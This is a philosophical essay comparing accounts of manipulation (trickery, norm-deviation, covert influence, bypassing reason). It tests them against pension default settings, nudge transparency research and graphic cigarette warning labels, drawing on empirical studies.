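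Klenk anticipates this answer and offers a wartime example from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville that, Klenk argues, a hidden effect on feelings can't explain. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. Those soldiers don't believe the promise, and the propagandists know this. But white soldiers can't be sure that the African American soldiers disbelieve it, or what their white comrades believe, so trust breaks down and the army withdraws the African American units. Klenk concludes that the Americans were manipulated even though they were aware of what was happening. The example is weaker than the one about the alcoholic, however. If nobody could be sure whom to rely on, withdrawing the units may have been a reasonable response to a situation the enemy had created. That looks like what Barnhill calls manipulating a situation rather than a person.

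The guilt trip is also awkward for anyone who wants to replace the covert-influence account with the trickery account. Mike thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents, so on the trickery account he isn't manipulating her, any more than the father who sincerely believes Brazil is deadly.

Klenk's second argument doesn't rely on such examples. Suppose a car salesman tries to play on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see the car. If manipulation must be successfully hidden, his act isn't manipulation when she happens to see through it. Klenk finds it odd that whether he manipulates her should depend on her reaction, or on luck. The requirement would also suggest that people who could have seen through a manipulator are partly to blame, and that governments should respond by educating the public instead of restraining manipulators.

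This argument is less persuasive than the case of the alcoholic. Many verbs describe acts that can fail because of the other person. Someone who tells a lie that nobody believes has not deceived anyone, but we can still blame them for lying. Similarly, the salesman can act manipulatively without manipulating the buyer. Klenk has some sympathy for this distinction but replies that the covert-influence account was supposed to define manipulative behaviour. A thief is also no less to blame when the traveller could have prevented the theft by watching his bag.

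Klenk credits the covert-influence account with one real advantage, a clear border between manipulation and coercion. If a person knowingly goes along with an open influence, it is hard to say what was wrong with it, and if the person doesn't go along willingly, the influence starts to look like coercion. Anyone who accepts that manipulation can be open has to draw the border another way, as Klenk does by asking whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons.

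### Three strengths of bypassing

On the bypassing-reason account, manipulation can be open, because a person can watch an influence at work without being able to reason about it. But "bypassing" can mean several things. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, lists the abilities that an influence might bypass. People can check their beliefs by the rules of logic, compare options in the light of their own values, revise those beliefs and values when they learn something new, and act on their judgment of what they have most reason to do. An influence might not use these abilities at all, use them too little, or use them but make them work worse.

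| Version | An influence is manipulative if ... | What the condition leaves unset |
|---|---|---|
| No deliberation | it produces the choice without any input from the target's deliberation | which part of the process has to be free of deliberation |
| Too little deliberation | it engages the target's deliberation less than it should | how much is enough, and how to measure it |
| Worse deliberation | it makes the target respond less well to reasons | which reasons count |

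The textbook example of influence without deliberation is a subliminal message that makes people buy a drink. Philosophers have invented purer cases. In one from Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into new values. But even cases like this may leave room for deliberation later. If a hypnotist gave someone a fear of flying, that person might then compare train times carefully. Whether the hypnotist bypassed the traveller's deliberation depends on whether we look at the fear or the choice of train.

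A larger problem is that hardly any real influence meets this condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that popular accounts of hypnosis and subliminal advertising almost certainly exaggerate their power, and that none of the tactics Irving might use on Tonya completely bypasses her capacity to deliberate. When he makes her feel guilty or exaggerates the drawbacks of her plan, she still thinks about what to do.

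Gorin gives an example in which the manipulator depends on the target's reasoning. Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he regularly quotes the Bible in support of his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and Scripture. His listeners infer that he is like them and treat this as a reason to vote for him. His plan wouldn't work if they couldn't draw inferences. The natural reply, as Gorin acknowledges, is to stop requiring that a manipulator avoid the target's reasoning entirely, which concedes that the strictest version of the account is false. Jones engages the voters' reasoning but leads it somewhere it would probably not have gone if they had known more about him.

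### How much deliberation is enough

Sunstein holds a more moderate version. His 2016 definition, which Klenk quotes, counts an action as manipulative "to the extent that" it does not "sufficiently engage" the target's ability to reflect and deliberate. "To the extent that" makes manipulation a matter of degree, while "sufficiently" implies a threshold, which the definition doesn't specify.

If the threshold for deliberation is high, far too many influences count as manipulation, including a candidate's smart suit at a job interview. According to the encyclopedia, one outfit on one day is little evidence of what somebody is usually like, so the suit gives the interviewer hardly anything to deliberate about. If the threshold is lower, the suit no longer counts as manipulation, but neither do many of Irving's tactics, because Tonya deliberates while he uses them.

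No single cut-off can sort influences correctly if an innocent influence engages less deliberation than a manipulative one. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how far an influence engages deliberation, a subliminal message might score 0, the interview suit 2 and Jones's biblical references 6. Any threshold high enough to count Jones as a manipulator also counts the job applicant as one.

A defender of the moderate version could let the threshold vary with the choice. Choosing a president calls for a good deal of deliberation, but picking an ice cream flavour calls for almost none, which explains why a smile at an ice-cream counter is harmless. A varying threshold helps less with the job applicant's suit, since hiring someone is also a serious decision. The defender might add that the interviewer also deliberates about things such as references and past work, so the decision as a whole involves enough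 thought. But Jones's voters may also think hard about taxes and foreign policy before they vote for him.

Klenk objects to the whole approach because people often have good reasons for thoughts, feelings and actions that they don't reflect on. For example, nobody would want a shout of "Duck!" to appeal to their capacity for reflection.

Sunstein's more recent definition, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), avoids the word "sufficiently" and describes manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Sunstein doesn't present this as the only possible definition, and says that many cases of trickery and covert influence also fail to respect that capacity. The new wording deals better with Jones, who uses his voters' reasoning without respecting it, and with the shout, which is not disrespectful. But people who disagree about whether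 an influence is manipulative are likely to disagree about whether it is respectful too, and measuring how much the target deliberated wouldn't settle the matter.

### Deliberation that goes worse

Under the remaining version, influence can be manipulative even if the target deliberates at length, provided that it makes the deliberation worse. Gorin examines several ways of defining "worse" here and rejects each of them.

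Manipulation might work by putting people into a state in which they can't reason properly. In Gorin's example, officials frighten the public before proposing a law that increases their own power. But manipulators can also exploit an existing flaw in people's reasoning. A doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to refuse a treatment tells her that 10% of patients die, instead of saying that 90% survive. Gorin considers this manipulation, even though the doctor hasn't put her into any unusual state.

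Perhaps, then, manipulators stop people's reasoning from serving their own goals and values. This definition covers the doctor, since the patient wants any treatment that might prolong her life. It doesn't cover James, who stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. James knows Jacques firmly believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God, so he finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James seems to have manipulated him into suicide, even though Jacques's reasoning served his existing values perfectly.

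To include James, the standard has to be what the target really has reason to do, whatever the target believes. Jacques may have been wrong to think that a life without God is worthless, in which case James exploited his mistake. Gorin replies that manipulators sometimes lead people to do what they really have good reason to do. In one example, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving you only sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before telling it. In another, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones. Nobody's reasoning went wrong in either case, but Gorin still counts both as manipulation.

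The liar and Green both treat reasons as tools, and offer good ones because good ones happen to work. In a later definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin calls manipulation "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it need not bypass or subvert the target's rationality. A process tracks reasons if it would have gone differently had the reasons been different. Green's influence did not track reasons, because she would have argued just as persuasively for the opposite policies if the polls had favoured them.

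The encyclopedia also describes a related view that Massimo Renzo published in 2025. Renzo thinks manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that those efforts fall short. The target may fail to do what there is reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. A voter whom Jones wins over might be choosing the best candidate, but partly for a piety Jones doesn't have. Renzo holds that manipulators exploit people's rational faculties and, like Gorin, denies that they bypass those faculties.

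An influencer can meet Gorin's condition without meeting Renzo's. Gorin's condition depends on how the influencer selects the means of influence, while Renzo's depends on what the influencer is trying to do to the target's response. If you follow sound advice because it is sound, you are responding well to your reasons, even if your adviser is preparing to lie to you. So the adviser seems to meet only Gorin's condition during those two months, unless the trust that the advice creates is itself a failure to respond well to your reasons.

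Both views must also say which reasons count, a question the encyclopedia raises. James didn't interfere with Jacques's response to the reasons Jacques believed he had. Whether he interfered with Jacques's response to the actual reasons depends on whether a life without God is worth living. The trickery and norm-deviation accounts face the same choice between standards, so the strongest version of the bypassing-reason account still needs norms.

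Bělohrad defends Noggle's account against Gorin's challenge. The idea that manipulators deceive people about their intentions explains most of these cases more simply. The adviser hides the coming lie, Green hides her real priority, Jones hides his doubts, and James presumably doesn't mention the inheritance. This explains what is wrong with their behaviour without assuming a fault in anyone's reasoning. The exception is the colleague who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic. He interferes with her ability to act on her own judgment, which is the first kind of interference Gorin considered.

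## Default settings

An employer who enrols staff in a pension at 6% of pay doesn't lie to them, frighten them or give them an argument. On most of the definitions, whether this manipulates the staff depends on why they stay in. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, examine three explanations from earlier research, which they call endorsement, ease and endowment. Staff may take the 6% as the employer's advice, find it less trouble to stay than to fill in a form, or see the pension as already theirs, so that leaving it feels like a loss.

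| Why the employee stays | Trickery | Norm-deviation | Covert influence | Bypassing reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6% as advice | Yes, if the employer thinks it is bad advice | Yes, if it leaves the employee with a worse view of what to save | Probably not, if the employee knows the employer chose the 6% | Probably not, since following advice is a way of deciding |
| Opting out is a bother | No, unless the employer tries to make it seem worse than it is | Only if the default makes the employee give the bother too much weight | No, since the employee knows about the bother | Only if the employee never really considers the matter |
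| The pension feels already theirs | Yes, if the employer aims at this feeling and thinks it unwarranted | Yes, if the feeling exaggerates what they would lose | Probably, since few people would trace the feeling to the default | Probably, since the feeling shapes the choice unexamined |

On the trickery account, the same 6% default pension contribution can be innocent at one firm and manipulative at another. Suppose one employer picks 6% because its pension adviser thinks this suits most staff. A second employer thinks its staff need to save 10% and would choose about that much if asked. It picks 6% to limit its matching contributions, and counts on staff to take the figure as advice. Only the second employer is trying to give staff a belief that the employer itself considers worse than the one they would otherwise have.

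Under the norm-deviation account, whether a default manipulates depends on what each employee ought to think, not on the employers' motives. This can produce surprising verdicts about the endowment effect. An exaggerated feeling of loss is a fault taken by itself, but it may lead someone who cares too little about old age to give the pension roughly the right weight. The default has then brought that person closer to the standard, much as the misleading message about subsidence helped the buyer who had panicked.

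The table leaves out employees who never learn that they have a pension. They have acquired no new belief or feeling, so the trickery and norm-deviation accounts have little to apply to. The strictest version of the bypassing-reason account seems to fit, because the employer gets its result without the employees deliberating, though it is odd to say that the employer influenced a choice they never made. On the covert-influence account, the verdict depends on whether an unread letter and a line on a payslip make the enrolment easy to discover.

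### Evidence on why defaults work

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the datasets with yes-or-no choices, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. The effects varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that the default reduced uptake.

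To find out why, the team had two trained coders rate how likely each study's design was to trigger each of the three mechanisms. Each extra point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. Designs that triggered endowment had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger than those that did not. Ease made no detectable difference (−0.05, standard error 0.15).

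Effort may still matter. The coders relied on descriptions of the studies, not participants' reports, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out, though governments and firms do. Jachimowicz and colleagues mention that Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarized statement. The finding on endowment is also fragile, since it was not statistically significant in one of the team's own checks.

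Newer experiments that tried to separate the explanations directly have produced conflicting results. *Default as advice?*, published by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, asked 1,076 people to make hypothetical decisions about their pension fund's investments. Between 45% and 50% chose a given option when nothing was preselected. Preselecting it added 19 to 28 percentage points, and preselecting it in a way that carried no implied advice still added 11 to 22. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that people were at least partly following the path of least resistance. Chikazoe, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) found in a randomized online experiment that endowment was the main driver. They then used brain scans to trace participants' thinking as they decided. A version of the abstract titled *Why Default Nudges Work* more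 cautiously describes the results as "consistent with" endowment driving the effect.

The effect of a default also depends on how long people have to decide. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021), defaults gave the desired option a clear advantage when people had to decide quickly, but little or none when they had longer. A new employee may have weeks to opt out of a pension but spend only a minute thinking about it, so it isn't obvious which result applies.

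This evidence doesn't establish a single explanation for why defaults work, either in general or for pensions. Even a decisive study of one firm would report an average, and two colleagues may stay in the same scheme for different reasons. On the norm-deviation account, the employer might therefore be manipulating one of them but not the other. The trickery account allows a single verdict if the employer had a definite idea of how the default would work. But an employer may know only that defaults raise enrolment, and have no view about why.

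### What automatic enrolment does to saving

Applying the norm-deviation account also requires knowing what the employee would have done without the default. The answer depends on the time period, because employees often do nothing for the first few months, but many join a pension scheme by themselves over several years.

In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in the contribution rate, or both. The new rules covered only people hired after a certain date, so the researchers could compare 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. At the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, it raised long-run saving by 0.6% of income. The full calculation for all nine firms also gave an average effect of 0.6% of income, compared with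 2.6% from a simpler calculation based on first-year contributions and optimistic assumptions about automatic increases.

Several things shrink the effect. Employees who weren't automatically enrolled raised their contributions faster than those who started with the default. People changed jobs often, some before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions, and withdrew 42% of their balances when they left. Many also rejected the automatic increases. In a larger sample of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third. Choi and colleagues warn that their sample of firms is small, although they find similar losses in larger datasets.

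So a default that looks powerful in the first year may mostly bring forward a decision that people would have made anyway. Anyone applying the norm-deviation account has to choose when to make the comparison. An employee who would have joined at 6% two years later is saving more today than she otherwise would, but perhaps not by the time she is forty. The small average effect also shows that these employees were far from helpless, but it doesn't show whether the employer was trying to manipulate them, which is what matters on the trickery account.

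### Whether a default gives a reason

A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre contrasts two ways of getting a friend to save more for retirement. You could work out with her what compound interest would do for her savings, or you could change the default on her form. According to the post, the first method gives her reasons to save, while the second bypasses her reasoning.

The philosopher Neil Levy (2019) argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that well-designed nudges work by giving people reasons, even if people don't consciously recognize them as such. People who set defaults usually choose options they think are good, so a default is an implicit recommendation, and it is rational to be guided by the recommendations of people who know more than you do. It may not matter that the process is quick and automatic. In Levy's view, a mental process counts as reasoning if its proper function is to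 respond to reasons according to their actual strength, and some fast, unconscious processes do this very well.

Levy gives the example of a study in which 54% of lung specialists, given a description of a patient, said they would order a scan. When others read that a colleague had already ordered the scan but that nobody had carried it out yet, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers considered this a bias, on the grounds that only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what those facts call for. People also rely more on defaults when they are tired or distracted. Levy thinks it makes sense to lean on advice when you are temporarily less able to work things out for yourself, though this pattern might also suggest that defaults exploit laziness.

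If Levy is right, people should follow a default less when they have less reason to trust whoever set it. Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found roughly this in laboratory experiments. Whether people accepted a default depended on how closely their interests matched those of the person setting it, and on how good their own information was. But in a second experiment, which fits Levy's view less well, participants were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. The information in the default can't explain this difference, so a default's influence may be only partly a response to reasons.

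In *Nudging for Judging that p*, Piedrahita and Vermaire accept that a nudge may give people some reasons, but argue that what makes it a nudge is the part of its effect that those reasons don't explain. In one of their examples, a politician hires a much-loved actor to read a campaign advertisement. Viewers learn that the actor appears in the advertisement, but the relevance of this fact to the politician's claims doesn't explain why viewers come to believe those claims. On this view, a pension default that worked entirely as good advice would not be working as a nudge. The disagreement with Levy is partly about the word "nudge". The bypassing-reason account's judgment of a default depends on how much of the effect would remain if people gave the default only the weight it deserves as advice.

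### Reasoning well and still being manipulated

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, is sympathetic to Levy's argument but thinks it needs a clearer account of the mental processes involved. Parmer argues that nudges work through people's dispositions to decide by simple rules. The rule most relevant to defaults, which Parmer calls the Status Quo Heuristic, is to do nothing if you don't know enough to make an informed choice. The default makes it possible to use this rule, but the person's own judgment that they know too little triggers it.

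According to Parmer, someone who follows such a rule can be reasoning well if the rule is a good one for the situation and the person can set it aside when they see reason to. An employee who knows nothing about pensions, and whose employer has consulted experts, does well to keep the 6% default. If she learns that the employer chose 6% to save money, she should stop treating it as a recommendation. Parmer notes that nobody seems to have tested directly whether people stop following such rules when they have reason to choose differently. If they didn't, the worry that nudges undermine people's control over their own actions would be much stronger.

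But Parmer doesn't think that good reasoning rules out manipulation. A grocer might put the snacks with the highest profit margins by the entrance and better snacks, at similar prices, by the tills. Many customers take the first snack that seems good enough, which is often a sensible way to shop. They can ignore the display but have no particular reason to, so they go home with worse snacks and the grocer makes more money. Parmer considers this manipulation, and it works because the customers reason in their normal, competent way.

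A pension provider could do the same thing by making its own adequate but expensive fund the default. The version of the bypassing-reason account that requires worse deliberation implies that the provider hasn't manipulated anyone who reasoned well. The covert-influence account would count this as manipulation if customers couldn't easily discover what the provider was doing. The trickery account might too, if the provider was trying to keep their attention away from cheaper funds it knew they ought to consider.

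### Food labels and food at eye level

Susser and colleagues judge a nudge by whether it is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in people's decision-making or tries to correct it. They therefore consider placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria manipulative, but not nutrition labels. The placement is meant to work unnoticed and relies on a bias towards whatever is easiest to see, whereas a label encourages people to slow down and think.

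The label and the shelf may both improve what people eat. Susser and colleagues distinguish between them, so by "correcting" a weakness they must mean helping people to decide better, rather than improving the result of a biased decision. The pension default is like the shelf, because it uses people's tendency to leave things as they are to counteract the effects of that tendency, and doesn't make them any better at decisions about money.

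The two tests can also give different answers. Suppose the cafeteria puts up a sign saying that the salad is at eye level because people tend to take what they see first. The arrangement still relies on the bias, but it is no longer hidden from anyone who reads the sign, so on the covert-influence account the cafeteria isn't manipulating those customers. Labels aren't entirely neutral either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nutrition information may subtly lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. A shopper can read the whole label without noticing this influence.

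Parmer's account would be less likely to class the shelf arrangement as manipulative. A diner who takes the first dish that is good enough, but would have looked further if she had cared more about lunch, may be reasoning well. The covert-influence and bypassing-reason accounts can therefore lead to different verdicts on the same arrangement.

### Telling people about the default

Defaults can influence people's choices without being secret. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers disclosed the default either before people filled in the form or afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The default still influenced their choices.

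In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns and colleagues (2018) let laboratory participants contribute real money to climate protection and set a default amount. They told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told others both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (2019) found that explaining how a default works can even make it more effective.

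De Marco and Douglas (2023) cite all three experiments in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*. They describe the research as limited and think its findings apply at best to some types of nudges. A hypothetical medical form and a small donation are both quite different from years of pension contributions.

What such results show about covertness depends on how it is defined. A default that still works when fully disclosed doesn't meet Strudler's condition, because its effect doesn't depend on the target's ignorance. But an undisclosed default can still be covert as Susser and colleagues define the word, even if disclosure would not have changed its effect.

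What the influencer discloses also matters. De Marco and Douglas separate three kinds of facts about a nudge. For the pension, these are that 6% is the default, that this makes people more likely to save 6%, and that the employer chose the default for that reason. The employer's letter states only the first. A member of staff could read it carefully and still not know that the default made her more likely to save 6%.

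De Marco and Douglas also distinguish four things that people mean by a "transparent" nudge:

- The nudger would be willing and able to defend the nudge in public.
- The nudger actually discloses it.
- The target could easily become aware of it.
- The target is aware of it.

An employer could meet the first standard without telling the staff anything. Under the covert-influence account, an influence counts as covert only if it fails both of the last two standards.

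### Resisting a nudge without noticing it

Many writers assume that people can easily resist a nudge only if they can easily become aware of it. De Marco and Douglas reject this with the example of a company that secretly puts expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level in its cafeteria. Jacob, an employee who has avoided such food for years, finds and buys something healthier. He doesn't know that the company placed the snacks to influence him, and perhaps could not easily have found out, but he resists the nudge without difficulty.

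De Marco and Douglas add the case of Liliana to answer a possible objection that Jacob wasn't tempted and so had nothing to resist. Liliana is on a diet and the snacks tempt her, but she reminds herself why she started the diet and walks past. Another objection is that she resisted only her own temptation, since nobody can resist a nudge they don't know about. They reply that resistance in that sense would be morally unimportant. If people can easily act on their own values despite a nudge, it is hard to see why they must also intend to defy it.

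Transparency can even make a nudge harder to resist. An employer might tell staff that it made the pension the default to help them save. Some would take this as a credible recommendation. Others would think harder about the pension, find that it suited them, and be less inclined to leave. This could help explain why disclosure doesn't reliably weaken defaults.

The company tried to influence Jacob covertly, and the attempt failed because of what he already wanted. His case is therefore a problem for anyone who thinks covert influence is objectionable because people can't defend themselves against it, but it isn't a counterexample to the definition of manipulation as covert influence.

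### Some default has to apply

Defenders of nudges often argue that defaults can't be manipulative because they are unavoidable. If a new employee does nothing, she is either in the pension scheme or out of it, and the employer has to decide which. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded subway train and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. But he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. He isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, the fact that people will always be subject to some non-rational influences doesn't by itself justify using those influences on purpose.

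The reply defeats the general argument, but it doesn't show that the pension default is manipulative. Jones could have tried not to push anyone, but an employer who knows how defaults work has no equally neutral option, because enrolling nobody predictably leaves some people with less saved. The employer could require every new employee to choose a rate, which Jachimowicz and colleagues list among the alternatives to defaults, but would still need a default for anyone who never returns the form.

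Some default is unavoidable, but an employer can avoid choosing one for a bad reason, so unavoidability matters most on definitions that depend on intention. An employer that has never thought about the matter, and whose payroll software happens to start everyone at 0%, isn't manipulating anyone on the trickery or covert-influence account. Another employer could give its staff the same form and may well be manipulating them, if it picked 0% because few people would bother to claim its matching contribution.

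### Mistake or saving of effort

Whether staff who stay at 6% are making a mistake matters to the norm-deviation account and to Noggle's later view that manipulation introduces a mistake. In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2022), the economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck show why an outsider often can't settle this by observing what people choose under different defaults. They use "normative ambiguity" to describe cases where an observer can see that a default affects people's choices but can't tell whether the effect reflects a mistake or something they have good reason to care about.

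In an invented example, one employee, Ana, would do best to save 5% of her pay, and another, Ben, 7%. Each loses the equivalent of €50 for every percentage point between their actual rate and their best one. Both behave as if changing the rate cost €150 in time and trouble.

If the default is 6%, each of them would gain only €50 by changing it, so both stay. If the default is 0%, Ana would gain €250 by changing and Ben €350, so both pick their ideal rate. An observer who saw all of these choices could work out that they act as if the trouble were worth between €50 and €250. But the choices are compatible with two quite different explanations:

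| | Total loss with a 6% default | Total loss with a 0% default |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the rate really costs €150 each | €100 | €300 |
| It really costs €10 each, and they exaggerate it | €100 | €20 |

If the trouble of switching is real, staying at 6% is sensible, because Ana and Ben each give up €50 to avoid a cost of €150. In that case, the employer should choose a default that few people will want to change. If the true cost is only €10, each loses €40 by staying, and a default of 0% is better because it gets both to choose for themselves. Goldin and Reck find the same split in a broad class of models, where the best policy may be to minimize the number of people who opt out or to push people to choose actively. Nobody can tell which is best without first deciding whether the default effect is a mistake.

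Economists disagree in this way about real pensions. Choi and colleagues describe a model by Taha Choukhmane in which a $250 switching cost, together with job changes and the rules on matching contributions, explains why people leave their pension settings alone. In their own model, present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present, makes automatic enrolment raise saving at first and then leads people to spend the money when they change jobs.

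Other evidence could help decide between such explanations. If the opt-out form takes ten minutes and employees say they have been meaning to fill it in for a year, it is hard to believe that avoiding the form is worth €150 to them. But even with a complete record of who opted out, someone still has to judge how much weight to give employees' reluctance to fill in the form.

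## Accurate messages that work through emotion or framing

Unlike a pension default, which few employees notice, a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is hard to miss. The picture is accurate, and most smokers can guess that the health agency behind it wants them to quit. If they already know that smoking causes lung disease, the picture mainly adds fear or disgust. The definitions differ over when causing such a feeling is manipulative.

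On the trickery account, whether a frightening picture manipulates smokers depends on whether the agency thinks the fear fits the danger. Officials who believe that smokers worry too little are trying to improve smokers' state of mind, as they see it. But an official who thinks smokers are already as frightened as they ought to be, and approves the same picture because more fear would cut hospital costs, is trying to manipulate them.

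On the norm-deviation account, whether an agency manipulates smokers by putting a frightening picture on cigarette packets depends on how dangerous smoking is and how frightened each smoker already was. Carl knows the statistics but never thinks about them when he lights up, so the picture probably brings his fear closer to what the danger warrants. Dana smokes two cigarettes a week and lies awake, convinced that they have already given her cancer, and the picture makes her fear even more excessive. On this account, the agency manipulates Dana but not Carl, even though it shows them the same picture.

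The covert-influence account gives the weakest grounds for calling the picture manipulative. In *Between Reason and Coercion*, Blumenthal-Barby (2012) observes that people are often quite aware when someone is influencing them through their emotions. Whether the picture is manipulative is less clear if the target must also understand how the influence works. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how bad it makes them feel, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. A smoker may know that the picture is disgusting without knowing that disgust can raise his estimate of the risk.

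On the bypassing-reason account, the verdict depends on whether fear can be part of deliberating about cigarettes or only interferes with it.

### Whether emotion belongs to reasoning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem with defining manipulation as bypassing reason. If emotion lies outside reason, then every emotional appeal is manipulative. That would include a common appeal to the Golden Rule, asking a bully to imagine being on the receiving end, as well as graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving. The encyclopedia cites Blumenthal-Barby for the point that these warnings are not obviously manipulative, even when they give people no new information.

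If emotion is part of reason, emotional appeals are no longer manipulative just because they are moving. But some surely are manipulative, such as Jack's reminder to Jill about the layoffs while they were discussing the holidays. The definition was supposed to distinguish his reminder from the warning about texting, but on this view it no longer does.

It doesn't help to use "manipulation" as a neutral word and call the lung picture a harmless case of it. As the encyclopedia points out, we would then need to know what separates harmless manipulation from the objectionable kind, which is much the same question.

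A defender of the bypassing-reason account might count an emotion as part of reasoning only when it fits the situation. This gives sensible verdicts on Carl and Dana, but it relies on the norm-deviation account's standard, so the bypassing-reason account would also need a norm for fear.

The philosopher Eric Cave instead distinguishes conscious from unconscious motives. According to the encyclopedia, what Cave calls motive manipulation works through unconscious motives, and he doesn't claim that all manipulation does. A smoker who quits because the picture reminds him that he doesn't want to die acts on a conscious motive, so the picture isn't motive manipulation. But Jack's reminder isn't either, since Jill knows that she wants to keep her job.

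Another test is whether the feeling responds to the facts. If the smoker learns that the lung in the picture belonged to a miner who never smoked, and his fear of cigarettes fades, the fear was responding to evidence about cigarettes. If he still feels sick whenever he reaches for the packet, the feeling was not responding to that evidence. This resembles Levy's test for whether a quick, automatic process counts as reasoning. It would let the bypassing-reason account separate some emotional appeals from others without setting a correct level of fear. But its results would probably differ between smokers, and perhaps between fear and disgust in the same smoker.

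Bioethicists commonly use "manipulation" for all influence between rational persuasion and coercion. Blumenthal-Barby would rather not use the word for this whole range, because doing so makes a manipulator of a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture, or of a husband who flatters his partner at the end of a hard day. Blumenthal-Barby suggests "nonargumentative influence" instead, with two subtypes. Reason-bypassing influence, such as defaults and framing, often goes unnoticed. Reason-countering influence, such as social pressure and induced emotion, works against people's reasoning, often in plain view. Blumenthal-Barby admits that emotion doesn't always lead people away from what they would have concluded by reasoning. This matters for the lung picture, because fear may help a smoker act on his own conclusion that he should quit.

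Neither subtype is automatically wrong. In a particular case, Blumenthal-Barby would ask whether the influence blocks or burdens anyone's options, whether people know that it is happening and how it works, and how they feel or would feel about it. The relationship between the two parties also matters, including what the person could reasonably expect from the influencer. A health agency may find these questions more useful than a verdict on whether its picture is manipulative. They don't determine which influences count as manipulation, and Blumenthal-Barby doesn't intend them to.

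### Making a true fact stand out

The lung picture also changes what smokers pay attention to. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, Noggle (2018) discusses nudges that give people no new information but make some feature of a choice more noticeable. Noggle considers such a nudge manipulative if it makes a fact stand out more than its relevance and importance to the decision justify, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. Noggle adds that these nudges don't seem manipulative at all if manipulation is understood as pressure, since making a fact noticeable puts no pressure on anyone.

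On this test, the lung picture probably doesn't manipulate most smokers, because one of the most important facts about cigarettes is that they cause fatal disease. A picture of a rarer harm is harder to judge. It might lead a smoker to worry more about going blind than about having a heart attack, even though every statement on the packet is true. But if he had never heard that smoking can damage his eyes, giving that risk extra prominence might only make up for earlier neglect.

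"True relevance" sounds like an objective standard, whereas Noggle's 1996 paper used the influencer's own standard. The change fits Werner's report that Noggle proposed an objective standard for policy questions in 2018. An objective standard is also harder to apply. An official can say honestly whether she thinks a warning about blindness deserves half of a cigarette packet, but deciding whether it really does means comparing blindness with everything else a smoker should consider, including the pleasure of smoking.

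### What smokers do with graphic warnings

In 2012, a US appeals court rejected a set of graphic warnings partly because it saw them as attempts to browbeat smokers. The psychologists Evans, Peters and colleagues examined that view in *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (2015). They suspected that bad feelings might lead smokers to read the warnings more carefully.

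Researchers recruited 293 adult smokers in Philadelphia and Columbus, Ohio, leaving out anyone who was likely to quit within a month. For four weeks, the participants received their own brand of cigarettes in packs with one of three randomly assigned labels. Some packs had a short text warning on the side. Others had the same text with a picture, covering about half of the front and back. A third version added an explanation of how every cigarette increases the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed the nine pictures for use on cigarette packs. The researchers analysed data from 244 people, who were exposed to the labels about 16 times a day.

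| Average result | Text only | Picture and text | Picture and longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling worse about smoking (1 to 7, where 4 is no change) | 4.52 | 5.30 | 5.09 |
| Reading the warnings closely (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.70 | 3.84 |
| Believing the warnings (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 6.51 | 5.99 |
| Parts of the labels recalled (0 to 29) | 3.92 | 4.98 | 5.13 |
| Perceived risk of smoking (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 5.41 | 5.19 |
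| Smoking-related diseases named | 3.61 | 4.09 | 3.88 |

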